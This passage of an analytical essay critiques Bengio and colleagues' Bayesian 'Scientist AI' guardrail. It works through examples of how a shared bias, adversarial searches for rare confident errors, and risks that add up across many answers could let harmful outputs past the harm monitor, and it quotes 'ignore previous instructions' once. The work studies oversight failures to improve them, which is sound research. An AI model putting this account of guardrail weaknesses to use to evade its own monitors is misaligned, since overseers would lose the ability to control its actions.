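With a million dimensions, 100 of them relevant to the harm, and a dangerous share of 1 per cent, the bound is about exp(−18,100). But if typical Predictors already have 1 per cent of their error on those 100 dimensions, the exponent is zero and the bound is 1. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous Predictors can stop being rare if harmful errors lie along directions that are common among Predictors with similar loss.

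Failed supposition could plausibly cause this. A model that leans towards the received view will underestimate every danger that view denies. Even without a goal, its errors will all go in the same direction because they have the same cause. A dangerous Predictor is defined by the effect of deploying it, not by its aims, so a Predictor with this bias can count as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm caused by honest, uncoordinated mistakes, but these mistakes are coordinated in effect.

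Training might even make the bias common. A random network has no bias towards the received view before training, but most networks trained on the same records might end up sharing one. If the dangerous fraction in a band rose from 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ to one in a hundred, C_bad would have to be at least 10¹⁹⁹⁹⁸. The theorem would still be true, but its bound would be at least one in a hundred.

Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because training contains no signal that points towards harm. They also say that systematic misreadings of statements would have to be rare and would usually conflict with the Predictor's outputs on paraphrases, implications and contradictions. A bias towards the accepted view need not cause such conflicts. For example, the scorer in the sliding-puck example could pass a coherence test while understating the evidence 45-fold.

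More training would remove the bias if the loss measured the distance to the exact posterior, but nobody can compute that posterior for theories this broad. If the practical loss relies on likelihoods with the same bias, the bias won't raise the loss and more training won't remove it, even though the design requires training to give substantial weight to questions about harm.

The proposed check is to compare Predictors within a narrow band of loss and test whether features of training, such as gradients or remaining errors, predict which ones are dangerous. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it. Random initialization almost never produces a network with low loss, so simple sampling can't measure the dangerous fraction in the low-loss bands, which matter most. Bengio and colleagues suggest that methods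 from statistical physics for sampling rare states might help.

A related objection is that a model's answers may not reflect what it has learned, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu described in 2021 as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer must write its reasoning as statements, which the Predictor then scores, so a hidden plan would have to appear in them or cause a pattern of serious errors. They consider the problem only partly solved, because some internal knowledge may never become a statement. Their reply also doesn't address shared bias, which involves no plan for an auditor to find, since a written explanation could openly state the received view and still be wrong.

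### How accurate the harm estimates are

A small example shows how a likelihood error could get past the guardrail. Suppose a new theory implies that releasing an answer has a 50 per cent chance of causing harm, while the received view puts it at 0.1 per cent. Withholding the answer has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm under both. Suppose also that the correct posterior of the new theory is 10 per cent, but the Predictor mixes the theory equally with the received view. This roughly halves the chance of harm predicted under the theory and, at worst, halves the likelihood of each of five observations that support it.

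| | Correct | With the bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posterior of the new theory | 10% | 0.35% |
| Chance of harm if the theory is true | 50% | 25% |
| Overall chance of harm if released | 5.1% | 0.19% |
| Rise in log-odds over withholding | 3.98 nats | 0.62 nats |

With a threshold of 1 nat, a correct guardrail withholds the answer, but the biased one releases it. Most of the underestimate comes from the posterior, because its errors multiply over the five observations. The biased guardrail similarly underestimates the danger of every other answer whose danger depends on this theory. When the received view implies that an answer is dangerous and a new theory implies that it is not, the same bias makes the guardrail too cautious.

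Bengio, Cohen and colleagues looked for guarantees on harm estimates in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They assume a countable list of theories that includes the true one, h*, and a posterior calculated exactly. One result is that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, however many observations arrive and even if they depend on one another:

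P(h* | D) ≥ δ × P(h*)

The reason is that the ratio P(D)/P(D | h*) has an average of 1 when h* is true, and a ratio of this kind has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. Dividing the prior of h* by this ratio gives its posterior. The overall harm estimate includes the true theory's prediction, weighted by that posterior, so

P(harm | h*) ≤ P(harm | D) / P(h* | D) ≤ P(harm | D) / (δ × P(h*))

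If the true theory has a prior of one in a thousand and δ is 0.05, the true chance of harm can be up to 20,000 times the estimate. To keep the true chance below 1 per cent, a guardrail would have to block everything with an estimated chance of harm above one in two million.

A tighter bound holds for independent observations. A guardrail can multiply each theory's posterior by the chance of harm that theory predicts, then select the theory with the largest product and use its prediction. Once there are enough data for the true theory to have the highest posterior, another theory can have the largest product only if it predicts a higher chance of harm. The guardrail therefore doesn't underestimate the danger.

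Likelihood errors weaken both guarantees. By the earlier bound, an error of up to 5 nats in each log-likelihood raises the factor from 20,000 to about 440 million, before counting any error in the predicted chance of harm. With a constant bias, this guarantee becomes useless when there is the most evidence. The tighter bound fails if a false theory keeps the highest posterior. A biased scorer can cause this no matter how much data arrives.

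Even exact estimates for single answers don't guarantee a safe deployment. Suppose a guardrail blocks any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by more than 0.1 nats. It would release 100 answers that each raise them by 0.09. If the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 9 nats, which turns a chance of one in a million into 0.8 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the risk of the whole deployment below the limit. They suggest that designers might divide the total allowed risk among the answers, but this requires knowing how the risks combine.

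### Caution measured against the posterior

A scientist AI should be uncertain when the evidence doesn't settle a question. Bengio and colleagues (2025) give the example of two explanations that fit the data equally well, only one of which implies that an action is harmful. Ordinary training may settle on either explanation, while a Bayesian system averages their predictions. If the explanation that implies harm gives it a probability of 0.9, the average is at least 0.45, which should be enough to block the action.

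This caution depends on the two likelihoods staying close. A bias of 0.1 nats per observation against the harmful explanation lowers its posterior from 50 to 0.7 per cent after 50 observations, and its contribution to the harm estimate from 45 to 0.6 per cent. A guardrail that uses the worst prediction among all plausible theories is more robust. With a cut-off of 0.5 per cent, it would still include the harmful explanation and block the action. But to allow for errors of up to 5 nats in either direction, the cut-off would have to be 22,000 times lower, and the guardrail might then block nearly every action.

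Bengio and colleagues define caution by how often the Predictor gives an extreme probability when the exact posterior does not. At a level of 2 per cent, for example, the Predictor fails on a question if it gives a probability below 1 per cent when the posterior is above 2 per cent, or above 99 per cent when the posterior is below 98 per cent. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training. But the proof assumes that the Predictor approaches the posterior on almost all the questions it receives in deployment, so it shows that accuracy implies caution, but not that training will produce either.

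"Almost all" also allows rare failures. If one question in a million gets a falsely confident answer, ordinary users will seldom encounter it, but an attacker can search for it. The safety argument does not cover adversarial questions, although Bengio and colleagues see reasons to expect partial protection. For instance, the system would record "ignore previous instructions" as something somebody wrote, not as an instruction.

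The posterior can itself be overconfident if every theory on the list is false, as in the example of the fair coin. Bengio and colleagues therefore require at least one correct causal model in the class, and they argue that natural language, mathematics and code can together express any scientific theory. But they count a model as correct only if it gives the true distribution of everything in it, including which facts end up in the dataset. In the number game, a correct model would have to specify whether the examples came from inside the concept or from the whole range. And having the correct theory in the class doesn't help if the Predictor misinterprets it when estimating its likelihood.

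The safety theorem also uses the posterior to measure danger. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, the exact posterior won't reflect it either, and a Predictor that causes the harm may not count as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues treat whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards as a separate question, which their theorems don't resolve.

### How far evidence from today's models applies

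The experiments in earlier sections are most relevant to the short-term version of the proposal. Bengio and colleagues (2025) would first fine-tune an existing language model as a guardrail, and would train a full Scientist AI from scratch only later. The fine-tuned model could keep the original model's difficulty with unfamiliar premises and its sensitivity to wording.

The Predictor in the 2026 design doesn't start from a pretrained language model, so those results apply to it only in part. Contextualization could remove one source of bias, since training would no longer treat a claim as true just because many people repeat it. But it wouldn't provide more data on rarely discussed theories, for which supposition seems hardest. Bengio and colleagues also cite the language skills of existing models to support the assumption that the Predictor will understand the statements it scores. If that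 inference is sound, the same models' failures should count as some evidence against the design.

They propose testing the assumption with pairs of statements that differ in one respect, such as a claim stated as fact and a report that someone made the claim, and with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. They add that fine-tuning a pretrained model with the new objective and contextualized data could show whether the approach improves on ordinary training. These tests would reveal inconsistent answers, but a Predictor that consistently favoured the accepted view could pass them. To detect that bias, one could build simulated worlds in which an unorthodox theory of a hazard is true and the exact chance of harm is known, then check whether the Predictor underestimates that chance on many questions at once.
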